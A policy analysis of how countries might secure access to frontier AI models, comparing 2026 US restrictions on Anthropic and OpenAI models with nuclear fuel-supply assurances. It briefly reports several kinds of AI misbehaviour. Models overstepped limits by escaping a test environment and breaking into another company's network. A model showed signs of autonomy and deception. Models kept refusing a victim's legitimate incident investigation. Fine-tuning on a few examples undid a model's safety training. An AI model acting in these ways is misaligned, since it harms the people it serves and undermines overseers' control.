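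The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that a voluntary review backed by the threat of export controls amounts to licensing. Kessler's testimony gives this argument some support. When a congressman asked whether the government could make the next company come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. Still, the government had not formally required anyone to submit a model, and OpenAI said it believed the short-term limit was the best route to wider availability.

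The administration announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but did not publish it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026). The framework was still secret on 13 October. Conner (2026), who also wrote the think tank's critique, reported in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models the framework covers, who has seen it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

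The government has some reason to keep its cyber tests secret, since publishing them would show attackers which abilities it worries about and perhaps how to hide them. A Semafor columnist suggests more simply that the testing methods are so immature that there is little to publish yet. But neither argument applies to the review procedure. The government could say who decides, how long a review may last and how to contest a decision without revealing any test questions.

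In a letter of 3 August (U.S. Senate letter, 2026), five Democratic senators asked the administration what its standards were for restricting a model, which officials were responsible, and how a company could present evidence or appeal. They also asked how the administration would avoid cutting off allied users who pose no risk.

### Allies outside the list

The European Union had the clearest grievance, because no European government had done anything to cause the Commerce Department's order. In early June, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos. The order ended that days later, according to *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), a comment from the London foreign affairs institute Chatham House.

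G7 leaders met in Evian, France, during the suspension, with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind present. Officials discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected countries access to the most advanced models. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, the meeting appeared inconclusive and the leaders did not discuss the order itself. Nobody announced which countries would qualify or what they would have to do. Countries left out of the scheme might object much as the states that voted against the first fuel reserve did, because it too would divide the world into two classes.

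Allies argue that they need access because software flaws cross borders. A hospital in Lyon may run the same operating system as one in Ohio, so an attacker who finds a flaw in it can attack both. When the government restored Mythos 5 only to American organisations, defenders elsewhere had to protect the same software without the best tool for finding its weaknesses. Allies also object to the procedure, because they had no notice or chance to put their case and could not see the criteria. RUSI contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, which gives European officials published powers to demand information about general-purpose models and to evaluate them.

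Washington can argue that if an adversary may soon have a similar model, it has reason to repair American networks first. Each new user also adds a possible source of a leak or a break-in, and the government can vet an American power company more easily than a foreign one. This argument is strongest for Mythos 5, which was always meant for a small group. It is weaker for Fable 5, which Anthropic built for the public, and weakest for Anthropic's foreign employees. As Rozenshtein noted, the order risked shutting out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The government exempted the foreign employees two weeks later, but only for Mythos 5.

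The five senators warned that customers would turn to Chinese models, and noted that the share price of one Chinese AI lab roughly doubled after the order. The rise reflects investors' expectations and doesn't show whether customers switched. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Gioino that companies choose Chinese open-weight models mainly because they are cheaper and easier to adapt, although he agreed that unpredictable policy made things worse. He added that Chinese officials were reportedly debating whether to keep their own best models from foreigners. A country that switched to Chinese models to avoid one government's control over access might therefore end up depending on the Chinese government's decisions.

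### Britain's testers

Britain had a closer relationship with the American companies than most other US allies did. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests leading models before release under voluntary arrangements with their developers. In the weeks before Fable 5 launched, the institute and other bodies helped Anthropic look for weaknesses in the model's safeguards.

By September the institute was losing that access. On 9 September Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not submitted its latest model to the institute. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported a second refusal within the month. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's cyber office had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them.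 A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, according to The Next Web's *White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold AI models* (2026). The official added that the developers were American companies and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

The institute's history makes that last claim doubtful. It had worked on Fable 5 before the June launch, and if the policy existed then, nobody seems to have applied it strictly. The stated aim is more reasonable, since a new model may reveal flaws in American networks, and a foreign agency that tests it early would learn of them too. But the institute's job is to find weaknesses in safeguards, and these are much easier to deal with if they are reported before launch. The June suspension might not have happened if a tester had found the bypass first.

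On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request and that American developers could again give the institute early access. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions, according to a Reuters report in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The British government was meanwhile preparing to call for tougher AI security and international regulation, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

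Press reports of the request and of its reversal came seventeen days apart, but the institute was already missing models two weeks before the first report. Britain also had no guarantee of access that it could enforce. Its access had depended on the companies' goodwill, and a request from their own government was enough to suspend it, so the White House did not need to issue an order that a court could review.

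### Limits set by the companies

Companies decided who could use advanced models well before governments took an interest. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages to give people time to study its effects. In 2026 it offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, through tiered access, while Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to invited organisations. The companies had strong reasons to be careful, and Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of much the same danger that the government cited two months later.

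Users are no better off when a company makes the decision. RUSI reports complaints from security researchers who cannot tell what level of access they have or how freely they may test a model. It asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what someone excluded from a tier can do about it.

Safeguards can also deny access to people who are entitled to use a model. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's network. The senators write that the victim had to use a Chinese model to investigate, because American models kept refusing requests that looked like hacking. The filter that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in June made such refusals more common.

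A company may also decide not to release a model at all. This takes nothing away from existing customers, so a guarantee against interruption would not cover it. Foreign governments could keep every service they had and still fall further behind the companies that build the models.

### Notice, reasons and appeals

| Restriction in 2026 | Who decided | Notice | Stated reason | Appeal | Duration |
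|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview kept from the public, April | Anthropic | Announced with the model | Ability to find and exploit software flaws | None known | About two months, until Fable 5 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 barred to foreigners, June | Commerce Secretary | None | None in the letter; later, risk from spreading the models | Licence application; one lawsuit, dropped | 18 days, longer for foreign users of Mythos 5 |
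| GPT-5.6 limited to selected partners, June | OpenAI, at the government's request | Announced on launch day | Government request, over security concerns | None known | 12 days to the reported approval |
| New models withheld from British testers, September | Companies, at the White House's request | None known | American systems to be secured first | None known | At least 17 days between press reports |

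Most of these restrictions were short, but customers could not have known that at the start, and none of the three government interventions came with a published end date. A hospital that has just lost a service needs to decide that day whether to replace it, before it knows how long the interruption will last.

The list is probably incomplete. Bloomberg obtained the June letter, Politico disclosed the September request, and the Telegraph reported its reversal. The government announced none of these when they happened. If a company quietly accepted a request and no journalist heard about it, foreign users would get the model late with no sign that anyone had asked for the delay.

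## Proposals for guaranteeing access to AI

Researchers have proposed four main ways for a country that cannot build frontier AI to secure a supply of it. The country can negotiate terms with the United States, build models jointly with others, accept safety rules in return for access, or keep open-weight models as a fallback. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) lists similar options and adds specialising in one part of the AI supply chain. The proposals date from 2023 to September 2026, and none of them binds any government.

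### Managed dependence

Merchant (2026), in *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, set out a detailed plan for Australia. The United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, published it two months after the June suspension. Merchant wants guarantees that Australia will get the most capable models without restriction, on a par with Americans' access, and that American companies will reliably run those models inside Australia for sensitive work, such as government services.

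Australia would negotiate with three parties. The US government would sign a technology agreement that names frontier AI as a priority and exempts Australia from export controls on models. AUKUS, Australia's defence pact with Britain and the United States, is a precedent. The US government certified Australia's export controls as comparable to its own, which allows defence trade without licences.

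AI companies would promise to give the Australian government new models on time, including on classified networks. They would also promise not to give Australian businesses less capable models, later releases or higher prices than American ones. Britain's memorandums with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI commit each company to deploying AI in government, but don't cover the wider market.

Data-centre operators would get planning approval, land and energy in return for access commitments covering capacity, continuity and price. Australia has published expectations for data-centre investors, but they do not yet include such commitments.

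Merchant argues that "a signed agreement is only as durable as the interest sustaining it." Australia would therefore invest in things the United States needs: processed minerals from outside China, sites for training American models, and security testing with its intelligence allies. Merchant concedes that none of these yet gives Australia enough leverage, but hopes that American companies with expensive hardware in Australia, and a US government that has publicly called Australia a trusted partner, would have a lot to lose by breaking the terms. Australia would never threaten to withhold anything, because a threat from a close ally would damage the trust that makes its contribution valuable.

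One objection is that the United States could break its promise anyway. The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access after lifting the June controls, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Washington had also tied its technology agreement with Britain to unrelated trade issues, which let it suspend the agreement as punishment. Merchant would therefore insist on a standalone agreement.

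That would not help if American officials had no intention of punishing anyone, because political backlash deters only officials who consider it. Leicht (2026) argues in *The Moonshot*, written within days of the June order, that the administration had not seriously considered how the order would affect allies.

A formal exemption would be stronger, since officials would have to remove Australia from a list before they could cut it off. But Australia would have lost the two models on 12 June even if it had held all three agreements. The order would not have covered Australians, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality and switched the models off for everyone. Anthropic's promise to the Australian government could hardly have obliged it to defy an American order, and the data centres in Australia would have kept running without the models. An exemption therefore also requires a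 technical way for the provider to separate exempt customers from the rest. Merchant also accepts that American law can reach American-run data centres abroad, and that Australia might lose a conflict between the two legal systems.

### Import deals and three kinds of risk

Leicht's *Import Imperatives* proposes a version of the same approach for middle powers generally. Governments would sign long-term framework agreements with AI developers, covering supply to the state and minimum terms for private customers. Ordinary subscriptions are too weak because young companies are still experimenting with their prices, products and markets.

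Leicht separates three risks and proposes a hedge for each. A supplier may raise prices or withhold its best version, so customers should use software that lets them switch models easily. A supplier may also ration access, because serving AI takes scarce computing power that the supplier could use for domestic customers or for training. Buying from data centres in several countries reduces that risk. The third risk is a complete cut-off, and Leicht offers only partial protection against it through secure domestic computers for national security work and a developer somewhat behind the frontier, such as France's Mistral, that allies sustain as a joint fallback.

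These hedges correspond roughly to the market, substitute suppliers and reserve in the IAEA's 2007 framework, although Leicht compares AI exporters with OPEC and Russia, not with nuclear fuel suppliers. The second hedge has the same weakness as substitute suppliers of nuclear fuel, because several American companies running data centres in several countries are all subject to the US government.

A contract would also be hard to enforce if the provider rationed access. Leicht warns that exporters can always feign a shortage that the contract does not cover. A judge would then have to decide whether the provider really lacked chips, and the provider would hold most of the evidence. The IAEA's Director General might similarly have to decide whether a missed fuel delivery had a commercial or political cause.

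### Building models jointly

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership that would pool computing power, researchers and data, and guarantee its members access to the models they develop together. The memo, written for Oxford University's AI governance initiative, argues that mid-sized economies must otherwise choose between depending on foreign systems and being weakened by not using them. It rejects negotiated access as the main solution.

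The memo leaves the form of that access to the founding members. They could license the models, run them centrally for all members, or publish them. They could also match each member's access to its contribution, using a version of the funding model at CERN, the European physics laboratory. The memo suggests that a partnership would be less likely than a single state to withhold its technology, because its members would have different strategic interests.

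The strength of the guarantee depends largely on whether one member hosts the models for everyone or each member holds its own copy. If one member hosted them, the others would be in the same position as Ukraine at Angarsk, where it owned shares in an enrichment company located in Russia. A member with its own copy would lose only later versions if it fell out with its partners.

In *Airbus for AI*, Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025) propose something closer to the second arrangement. A Public AI Company would share the first, general stage of training among national bodies, as the European aircraft maker Airbus shares production. Each country's body would then adapt, own and run its own model, just as national airlines own the Airbus planes they fly. The company could start with two laboratories and a team of ten. They estimate that it could build a first product from existing open models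 in three months, with about $150,000 of computing time.

Such a small start proves that laboratories can cooperate but doesn't produce a frontier model. Tan and colleagues worry more about politics, since each government will favour its own companies. They would ban permanent national quotas and plan in advance how to close the company if it failed.

In *Access is Not Safety*, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey make a different case for joint development. A country that buys AI, even on excellent terms, has no say in how the developer trains and tests it or how fast it proceeds, they argue. They cite the July escape of OpenAI's models and the signs of autonomy and deception that Britain's AI Security Institute reported in Mythos 5 during cyber testing. A supply guarantee would have given Sweden, where both writers are based, access to these systems but no influence over such problems. A partnership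 would give its members influence, although they concede that it would not automatically be more careful.

### The price of independence and the need for chips

Cost is the main objection to building models jointly. Leicht estimates that a serious attempt to reach the frontier would cost about $500 billion over four years, more than 3,000 times the cost of the LEU Bank. About $275–300 billion of this would buy roughly 3 million advanced chips and house them in data centres drawing 5–6 gigawatts. Another $25 billion would buy out existing companies for their staff and technology. Leicht calls these figures rough guesses and says readers can treat the essay as either a plan or a demonstration that no plan could work.

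Abecassis and colleagues give much smaller numbers than Leicht. They project that in 2028 a leading computer cluster will cost $20.6 billion and a leading training run $6.6 billion, and they point to more than €20 billion in existing EU commitments. Their estimates cover one cluster and one run, though they say leading companies may undertake several runs a year. Leicht's estimate covers four years of training, experiments and internal use.

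The smaller budget could be enough if the partnership found a cheaper method. The memo cites DeepSeek and Mistral, which came close to the frontier while spending less. Leicht replies that the low training costs often quoted for Chinese models leave out most of the research spending needed to get there. A cheaper method is worth trying, but a government that wants assured access cannot yet rely on it.

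The partners would also need foreign chips. Abecassis and colleagues assume continued access to computing hardware sold largely by American companies. New methods let data centres in different countries train one model together, but nobody has yet demonstrated the latest methods at the largest scale. These methods also do not add computing power, and according to Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, Europe has only about a tenth as much in operation as the United States.

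Washington might use this dependence to discourage the project. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), it could attach licence conditions to chips or tighten cloud contracts. The paper also describes a draft State Department letter, first reported by Reuters, to countries that had signed an American statement on AI. According to the draft, membership of Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain group, rules out joining "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. Reuters could not establish whether officials would send it. The apparent target was a Chinese organisation, but the wording could also cover a partnership of allies. The condition resembles the 2005 offer of fuel to countries that gave up enrichment, but Brookings mentions no assurance of supply in return.

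The United States could also divide the partners. Leicht suggests that it might offer Britain data-centre investment and an exemption from export controls in return for staying out. Members would therefore have to commit most of their money and infrastructure in advance and accept limits on withdrawing them. Countries outside the core could pay for guaranteed access one tier below the members, without a full vote.

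The memo lists CERN, Airbus, the ITER fusion reactor, the satellite consortium Intelsat and the Human Genome Project as precedents. It omits Urenco and Eurodif, which are closer in one respect, because their members pooled money for a technology that suppliers also wanted to contain. Iran's experience in Eurodif shows the risk to members of owning part of a project without holding its product.

### Chips in return for safety rules

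*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2025) proposes using access to advanced chips to reward countries for regulating AI. Governments would first require developers to report and assess large training runs. An International AI Agency would then harmonise the national rules and check compliance, eventually by auditing data centres. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. They could reconsider once the state complied.

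The fourth institution is a joint project in which the United States, its allies and leading companies would train frontier models. Belfield compares it with the F-35 fighter programme, in which a country's partnership tier reflected how much it paid and how early it got the aircraft. Cullen O'Keefe's 2024 essay *Chips for Peace*, named after Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace", had outlined a related bargain in which the United States and its allies would regulate frontier AI, share its benefits, and use their control of chips to stop outsiders from undercutting the rules.

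A small group of countries could enforce Belfield's agreement, because many steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. Chips also go out of date so fast that a buyer cannot rely on a stockpile. This gives exporters more power over a state that breaks the rules, but leaves a customer that follows them just as vulnerable to a cutoff.

The agreement also falls short of a supply assurance, because compliance would make a state eligible to buy but would not oblige any exporter to sell. A later phase might weaken the customer's position further. Belfield discusses chips that slow down or stop without continuing signed approval from another party. This is meant to disable smuggled chips, but whoever controlled the approvals could also disable a lawful customer's chips. A country that had bought chips and installed them at home would then depend on its supplier almost as much as a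 user of a hosted model does.

Belfield draws more on the Non-Proliferation Treaty than on fuel supply, and makes two errors about the treaty. The paper dates it to 1967, but governments signed it in 1968. The paper also describes Article III as allowing nuclear exports only to states found compliant with IAEA safeguards. The article instead requires safeguards on the exported material itself, which is why the United States could lawfully fuel Tarapur in the 1970s while India kept other plants closed to inspectors. The closer model for the Secure Chips Agreement is the American law of 1978, which required safeguards on all of a customer's peaceful nuclear activities.

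Belfield anticipates the complaint that the agreement would divide the world into states that may have a dangerous technology and states that may not. Large chip importers without strong AI regulation, such as Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, might resent it. Belfield replies that export controls already restrict many buyers, and the agreement would at least show them how to regain access. This is a good argument for countries that cannot buy chips today, but those that can would be accepting audits and chip tracking to keep what they already have. States receiving guaranteed fuel accepted conditions mostly where they had already made the same promises elsewhere, so it would probably be harder to persuade countries to accept new inspections.

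### A distributor with the fuel bank as precedent

Of these proposals, only Ho and colleagues' plan for a Frontier AI Collaborative cites the fuel bank as a model. The Collaborative would develop models or buy access from existing companies, then supply societies that the market serves badly. It could negotiate prices as Gavi, the vaccine alliance, negotiates bulk contracts for poor countries. Membership could depend on joining an agreement on AI safety or limiting military AI, and the Collaborative might have to exclude states likely to use the technology for non-peaceful ends.

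Ho and colleagues, citing Rauf's history of the fuel bank, describe it as a way for an international organisation to hold and control a powerful technology. That is accurate, since the IAEA owns the uranium. But the bank supplies a country only after its normal supply has failed, whereas the Collaborative would be a regular supplier. The Collaborative is more like the bank Eisenhower proposed in 1953, which would have allocated uranium for everyday civil uses.

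The Collaborative's designers would learn more from the IAEA's dispute over flags than from the bank itself. If the Collaborative bought hosted access from an American company, the US government could stop the service to some or all members. The Collaborative could guarantee access only if it held the model weights or obtained a waiver from the supplier's government.

Ho and colleagues also doubt that access would be enough for societies that lack the means to use advanced AI. The Collaborative could pay for education and infrastructure as well, but the cost would be substantial, and the money might do more good in other development programmes. To limit misuse, they suggest restricting the movement of model weights, which would keep the most powerful systems hosted. Tighter restrictions would make the models safer but give members less independence.

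### Open weights as a fallback

Brookings recommends that middle powers maintain open-weight models for use when access to proprietary ones fails, stockpile advanced chips, and make sure they can move their work between providers. The open-weight models are the nearest equivalent to a fuel reserve in any of the proposals, and nobody has to approve access to them because the user already has them.

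The first problem is that open models trail the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues put the gap at about three months for certain capabilities and more than six months in their general comparison. Merchant thinks a lagging model cannot replace a frontier one, particularly for defence, where an attacker may have something better. For other work, the older model should be compared with having no service at all. A ministry translating letters could manage with last year's model, while a team searching for unknown software flaws might not. The fallback would therefore protect ordinary public services better than national security.

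Misuse is another danger, and it is harder to contain because nobody can recall an open model. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press companies not to publish models that pass dangerous thresholds, so the gap between open and closed models could grow. The risk of misuse is a strong objection to paying companies to publish their most capable systems, but a much weaker objection to storing a model that is already public, since an attacker can download the same file.

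Future supply is also uncertain. Leicht points out that American companies have trouble earning money from models they give away, and that China might stop publishing its best ones once other countries rely on them. A stored copy would still work after such a decision, but it would fall behind as new models came out. Its licence may also limit how it can be used. Meta's Llama licence, for example, prohibits most military uses, so a defence ministry could have a copy without the right to use it.

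Finally, the user needs computers. Brookings gives the example of Noetra, a Japanese project that plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips to build models for robots and industry. Its models and data would be Japanese, but the United States could still restrict the hardware the project needed to expand.

### Clauses that the proposals lack

None of these proposals includes draft wording for a revocation trigger, a notice period or a tribunal procedure. The table lists what each would offer instead.

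| Proposal | What is guaranteed, and to whom | Main condition | Who could revoke it | What backs the promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant's three layers | Parity with American users, for Australia | Alliance with the United States, useful assets | US government, AI companies, data-centre operators | American interests in Australia |
| Leicht's import deals | Contracted supply for governments and minimum terms for business | Payment and a long-term agreement | Developers and their governments | Competition, spare suppliers, a joint fallback |
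| Abecassis and colleagues' partnership | Joint models, for members | Contribution of money, computers, data or staff | Partners, depending on the rules; chip suppliers | Shared ownership |
| Tan and colleagues' company | A national model that each member owns | Participation through a national body | Nobody for existing copies; partners for later versions | Possession of the model |
| Belfield's chips agreement | Eligibility to buy advanced chips, for compliant states | Safety rules and monitoring | Exporting states | Control of the chip supply |
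| Ho and colleagues' Collaborative | Affordable access, for underserved countries | Possibly membership of a safety agreement | The Collaborative and its suppliers | Pooled funds and contracts |
| Open-weight fallback | A model the user already holds | Licence terms and enough computers | Nobody for existing copies | Possession of the file |

Under Belfield's proposal, a state would lose its chips after a finding of non-compliance, which is the closest any of the proposals comes to a defined trigger. The paper does not say how much warning the state would get or where it could appeal. Despite their gaps, the fuel agreements are more specific. The Angarsk agreement includes a year's notice, Britain's scheme lists the safeguards findings that suspend a licence, and the LEU Bank's host agreement provides for three arbitrators.

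Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) argues that an access clause would have to specify what determines the capability allies receive, when the United States may restrict it, and what protects them against abrupt withdrawal. In return, allies with the best access would accept common cybersecurity standards, report incidents, control their end users and limit onward transfers. The article recommends reserving revocation for emergencies instead of using it as a routine means of pressure, but leaves the wording to negotiators.

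The word "emergency" would need a definition. David Sacks defended the June order as a last resort against a dangerous weakness, so a clause that simply allowed revocation in emergencies would have permitted it. The clause would have constrained the Commerce Department only if it required someone outside the department to confirm the danger within a fixed time, and restored access automatically if nobody did.

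## Where the comparison between fuel and AI holds and fails

The clauses in the fuel agreements depend on physical facts about uranium. A year's notice helps a reactor operator because the reactor runs on the fuel already inside it. The IAEA can certify that a state has not diverted its declared material because inspectors can weigh that material. A user of hosted AI holds no such reserve, and inspectors have no material to weigh, so some of the clauses need rewriting and a few do not apply.

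### Stored uranium and stored models

Stored LEU does not go out of date, but a stored AI model does, because its abilities stay the same while users come to expect more. The cylinders of LEU that arrived in Kazakhstan in October 2019 could still be made into a good reload for a reactor today. A copy of GPT-2 saved when OpenAI published it that same year would still run exactly as it did, but no hospital would now use it to summarise a patient's notes.

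Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far behind such a copy would be. For each open model, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached its score on an index that puts models of different years on one scale. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day for every day a model sits in storage, and Kimi's was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

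Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, 177 days before 3 December. A customer who lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June and wanted an American open-weight model of about the same standard would have had to wait until Amazon published Ergo on 1 December.

How far open models lag behind the leading ones depends on the test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its general index. In October its researcher Barry reported a lag of 6 to 7 months on cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. An old model is least useful in cybersecurity because the attacker may have a new one. *How far behind are open models?* analysed 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or not,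 which may explain part of the difference. A hospital's own records are more like a private test, so the hospital should plan for the longer lag.

Any government can refresh its reserve of AI models for free by downloading new open models, as long as companies keep publishing them. But it also needs computers to run them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count in which only 39 countries hosted public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offered the chips that AI needs. A country with a stored model but no chips is in much the same position as one with low-enriched uranium (LEU) but nobody to fabricate it into fuel.

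### The first day without supply

A reactor that loses its supplier halfway through an 18-month cycle has nine months of fuel in the core, plus whatever the operator keeps in store. Fable 5's users had a few hours before they lost access. The suspension lasted 18 days, which a reactor operator could have ignored. That is shorter than the notice the IAEA must give Kazakhstan before it ships any LEU, which is 30 days for the route alone.

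Switching to a replacement can also be much faster with AI than with fuel. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, tried the Chinese model on the day it launched, using a general command that works with any service that follows OpenAI's connection format and needs little more than a new address, a key and the model's name. For a hospital, the slow part would be checking that the new model does not make different mistakes with prescriptions. This could take weeks, but the hospital can do it before any cut-off. A second model that staff have already tested is the closest AI equivalent to a fuel reload kept in storage.

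### Suppliers and substitutes

Low-enriched uranium of a given enrichment is the same whoever made it, but a fuel assembly has to fit the reactor. The interfaces to AI models are fairly standard, but the models behave differently, even when their overall scores are close. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). A customer in a dispute with one of these companies could probably move most of its work to another.

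The number of suppliers is similar too. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, counts four substantial providers of closed models, and four companies do almost all of the world's enrichment. But the enrichment companies operate under several governments, including Russia's, China's and France's. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all subject to American law, so the US Commerce Department could cut a country off from the leading closed models by sending a letter to each of the three companies.

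Belfield notes that each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. In Belfield's view, this concentration makes international control of advanced AI more practical. The concentration also makes a cut-off more damaging, which strengthens customers' case for a guarantee.

China is the main source of AI outside American control, and customers can keep its open models. Kimi K3.1 Pro also costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5 when Moonshot hosts it, according to Willison.

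### Control after delivery

Once LEU has reached a customer, the supplier may have a legal right to block its resale or demand it back, but cannot disable it remotely. The customer holds the uranium, the contract limits its use, and inspectors check how it is used. Today's AI services offer no such middle arrangement. With hosted access, the customer never holds the model, and with open weights, the supplier loses control once the model is downloaded. Gomes cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten examples, for less than $0.20, undid the safety training of a hosted model that customers were allowed to fine-tune. The provider of a hosted model can stop offering fine-tuning, but nobody can stop people from fine-tuning a model they have downloaded.

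New chips might make something like the fuel arrangement possible for AI. Gomes describes operating licences that a chip can check offline and that need periodic renewal. If an American model ran in a customer's own data centre under a six-month licence and the supplier refused to renew it, the customer would still have up to six months to find a replacement, just as a reactor operator can look for another supplier while using the fuel already in the core. The length of the licence would matter as much as who signed it, because a licence renewed every day would give no more protection than hosted access.

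The hardware is not ready for this. Gomes reports that most secure computing of this kind still runs on ordinary processors, while the graphics chips that AI normally uses are on average 12 times faster. Older chips without a licensing feature will also stay in use for years.

### Counting material and watching conduct

Chips are the closest thing in AI to nuclear material that an inspector could count. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews the debate over whether counting them would work. Sceptics point out that chips are not radioactive and so are harder to detect than uranium, and that the release of a trained model has no nuclear parallel. Mauricio Baker, in one of the studies reviewed, argues that inspectors could make the problem manageable by concentrating on hardware.

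Even a perfect count of a country's chips would show only whether it could train a large model, not how people were using one. Misuse of a hosted model depends on what its users do, and Anthropic had hundreds of millions of users when it switched off Fable 5. A government can take responsibility for its uranium because it licenses the few organisations that hold any, but it cannot do the same for how everyone with a laptop uses AI.

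The provider can monitor that conduct. Anthropic kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. In some ways the provider has a closer view than an IAEA inspector, because it holds the requests themselves. But the records belong to the provider and may contain patients' details. The customer's government cannot check them, so a judgement on whether a country is in good standing would rest on the provider's evidence alone.

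### What a country does after a cut-off

A country that lost its fuel supply might enrich uranium. The corresponding step in AI would be to train a frontier model. Few countries could afford to, and Leicht observes that even firms close to the frontier are struggling, with xAI now renting its computers to Anthropic. A country that succeeded would become a new competitor to Washington but would have broken no treaty. The threat that gave fuel buyers some bargaining power is therefore weaker in AI, because it is less believable and would alarm suppliers less.

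A cut-off customer is more likely to switch to a Chinese or open-weight model, or its employees may use whatever they can reach. Gomes argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push users into unmonitored channels. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders that Gomes cites, 69 per cent suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced chips. These facts show that people get round bans, but not how many would do so after a foreign government's order.

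If Gomes is right, a cut-off leaves the supplier government less able to detect misuse, and its companies lose business. This is a reason to offer a guarantee, but a less pressing one than the fear of another nuclear-armed state. That difference may help explain why six governments put a joint fuel proposal to the IAEA in 2006, while the G7's talks on "trusted partners" for AI ended without a joint proposal.

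### The LEU Bank's rules for hospitals and banks

In C, a hypothetical mid-sized country, the 60 hospitals check prescriptions and the 12 banks look for fraudulent payments with an American model that runs on the provider's computers. An international body keeps a comparable model running on computers outside American control, and C applies to use it after being cut off from the American one. The table adapts the IAEA's five criteria for releasing fuel, then the terms of its supply agreements, to this case.

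| LEU Bank rule | Version for country C | Does it carry over? | Who could certify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptional circumstances have disrupted supply to a power plant | An order or a provider's withdrawal has stopped a listed service for 24 hours | Yes | C's health ministry and bank supervisor, from service logs |
| The state cannot get LEU by any other means | No other lawful model does the listed task to a set standard | Needs a new measure: test results on that task | An independent laboratory, before any crisis |
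| The IAEA found no diversion of declared material | C has acted on reports of serious misuse | No equivalent: there is no material to count | Only the provider has the records |
| No safeguards issue is before the Board | No complaint about C is before an agreed panel | No equivalent: no such panel exists | Nobody yet |
| A comprehensive safeguards agreement is in force | The listed hospitals and banks accept logging and audits | Needs a new measure: share of accounts audited | Outside auditors, under C's privacy regulator |
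| The state pays the full cost of restocking | C pays for its use and a share of the standby computers | Yes, with a standing charge | The body's accountants |
| LEU only for power-reactor fuel | Model only for the listed services | Needs a new measure: share of requests outside them | The body that runs the model |
| No weapons or military purpose | No military use and no attacks on other people's systems | Needs a new measure: a line between attack and defence | No neutral body yet |
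| No further enrichment, reprocessing or re-export without consent | No resale, copying or removal of safeguards without consent | Yes if hosted; not enforceable if downloaded | The body that runs the model |
| Safeguards, safety and physical protection standards apply | Security standards apply to accounts, and C reports incidents | Yes | C's cybersecurity agency |

The disruption test is the easiest clause to transfer, and C could prove its case faster than country B could. B has to show that a shipment will not arrive, whereas C's hospitals can show that the service has stopped responding. Payment is not a serious obstacle. Suppose C's institutions send the model two billion tokens a day and receive 200 million back (a token is a fragment of text, usually shorter than a word). At Kimi K3.1 Pro's prices of $2 and $10 per million tokens, that costs $6,000 a day, or $108,000 for 18 days,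 a tiny fraction of the price of an LEU reload. The body's main expense would be computers that stand idle between emergencies.

The market test needs much more work for AI. B either finds LEU of the right enrichment or does not, but C will always find some model, so somebody has to decide how much worse a substitute can be and still count. To use invented figures, if the American model catches 95 of every 100 dangerous prescriptions in a test, C can probably manage with a substitute that catches 93, but it cannot manage with one that catches 70. A laboratory can run this comparison only in advance, while both models are available.

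The clause on attacks is difficult because a bank and a criminal do the same thing when they look for flaws in the bank's software. The difference is that the bank owns the computers, and the request a model receives does not reliably show who owns them.

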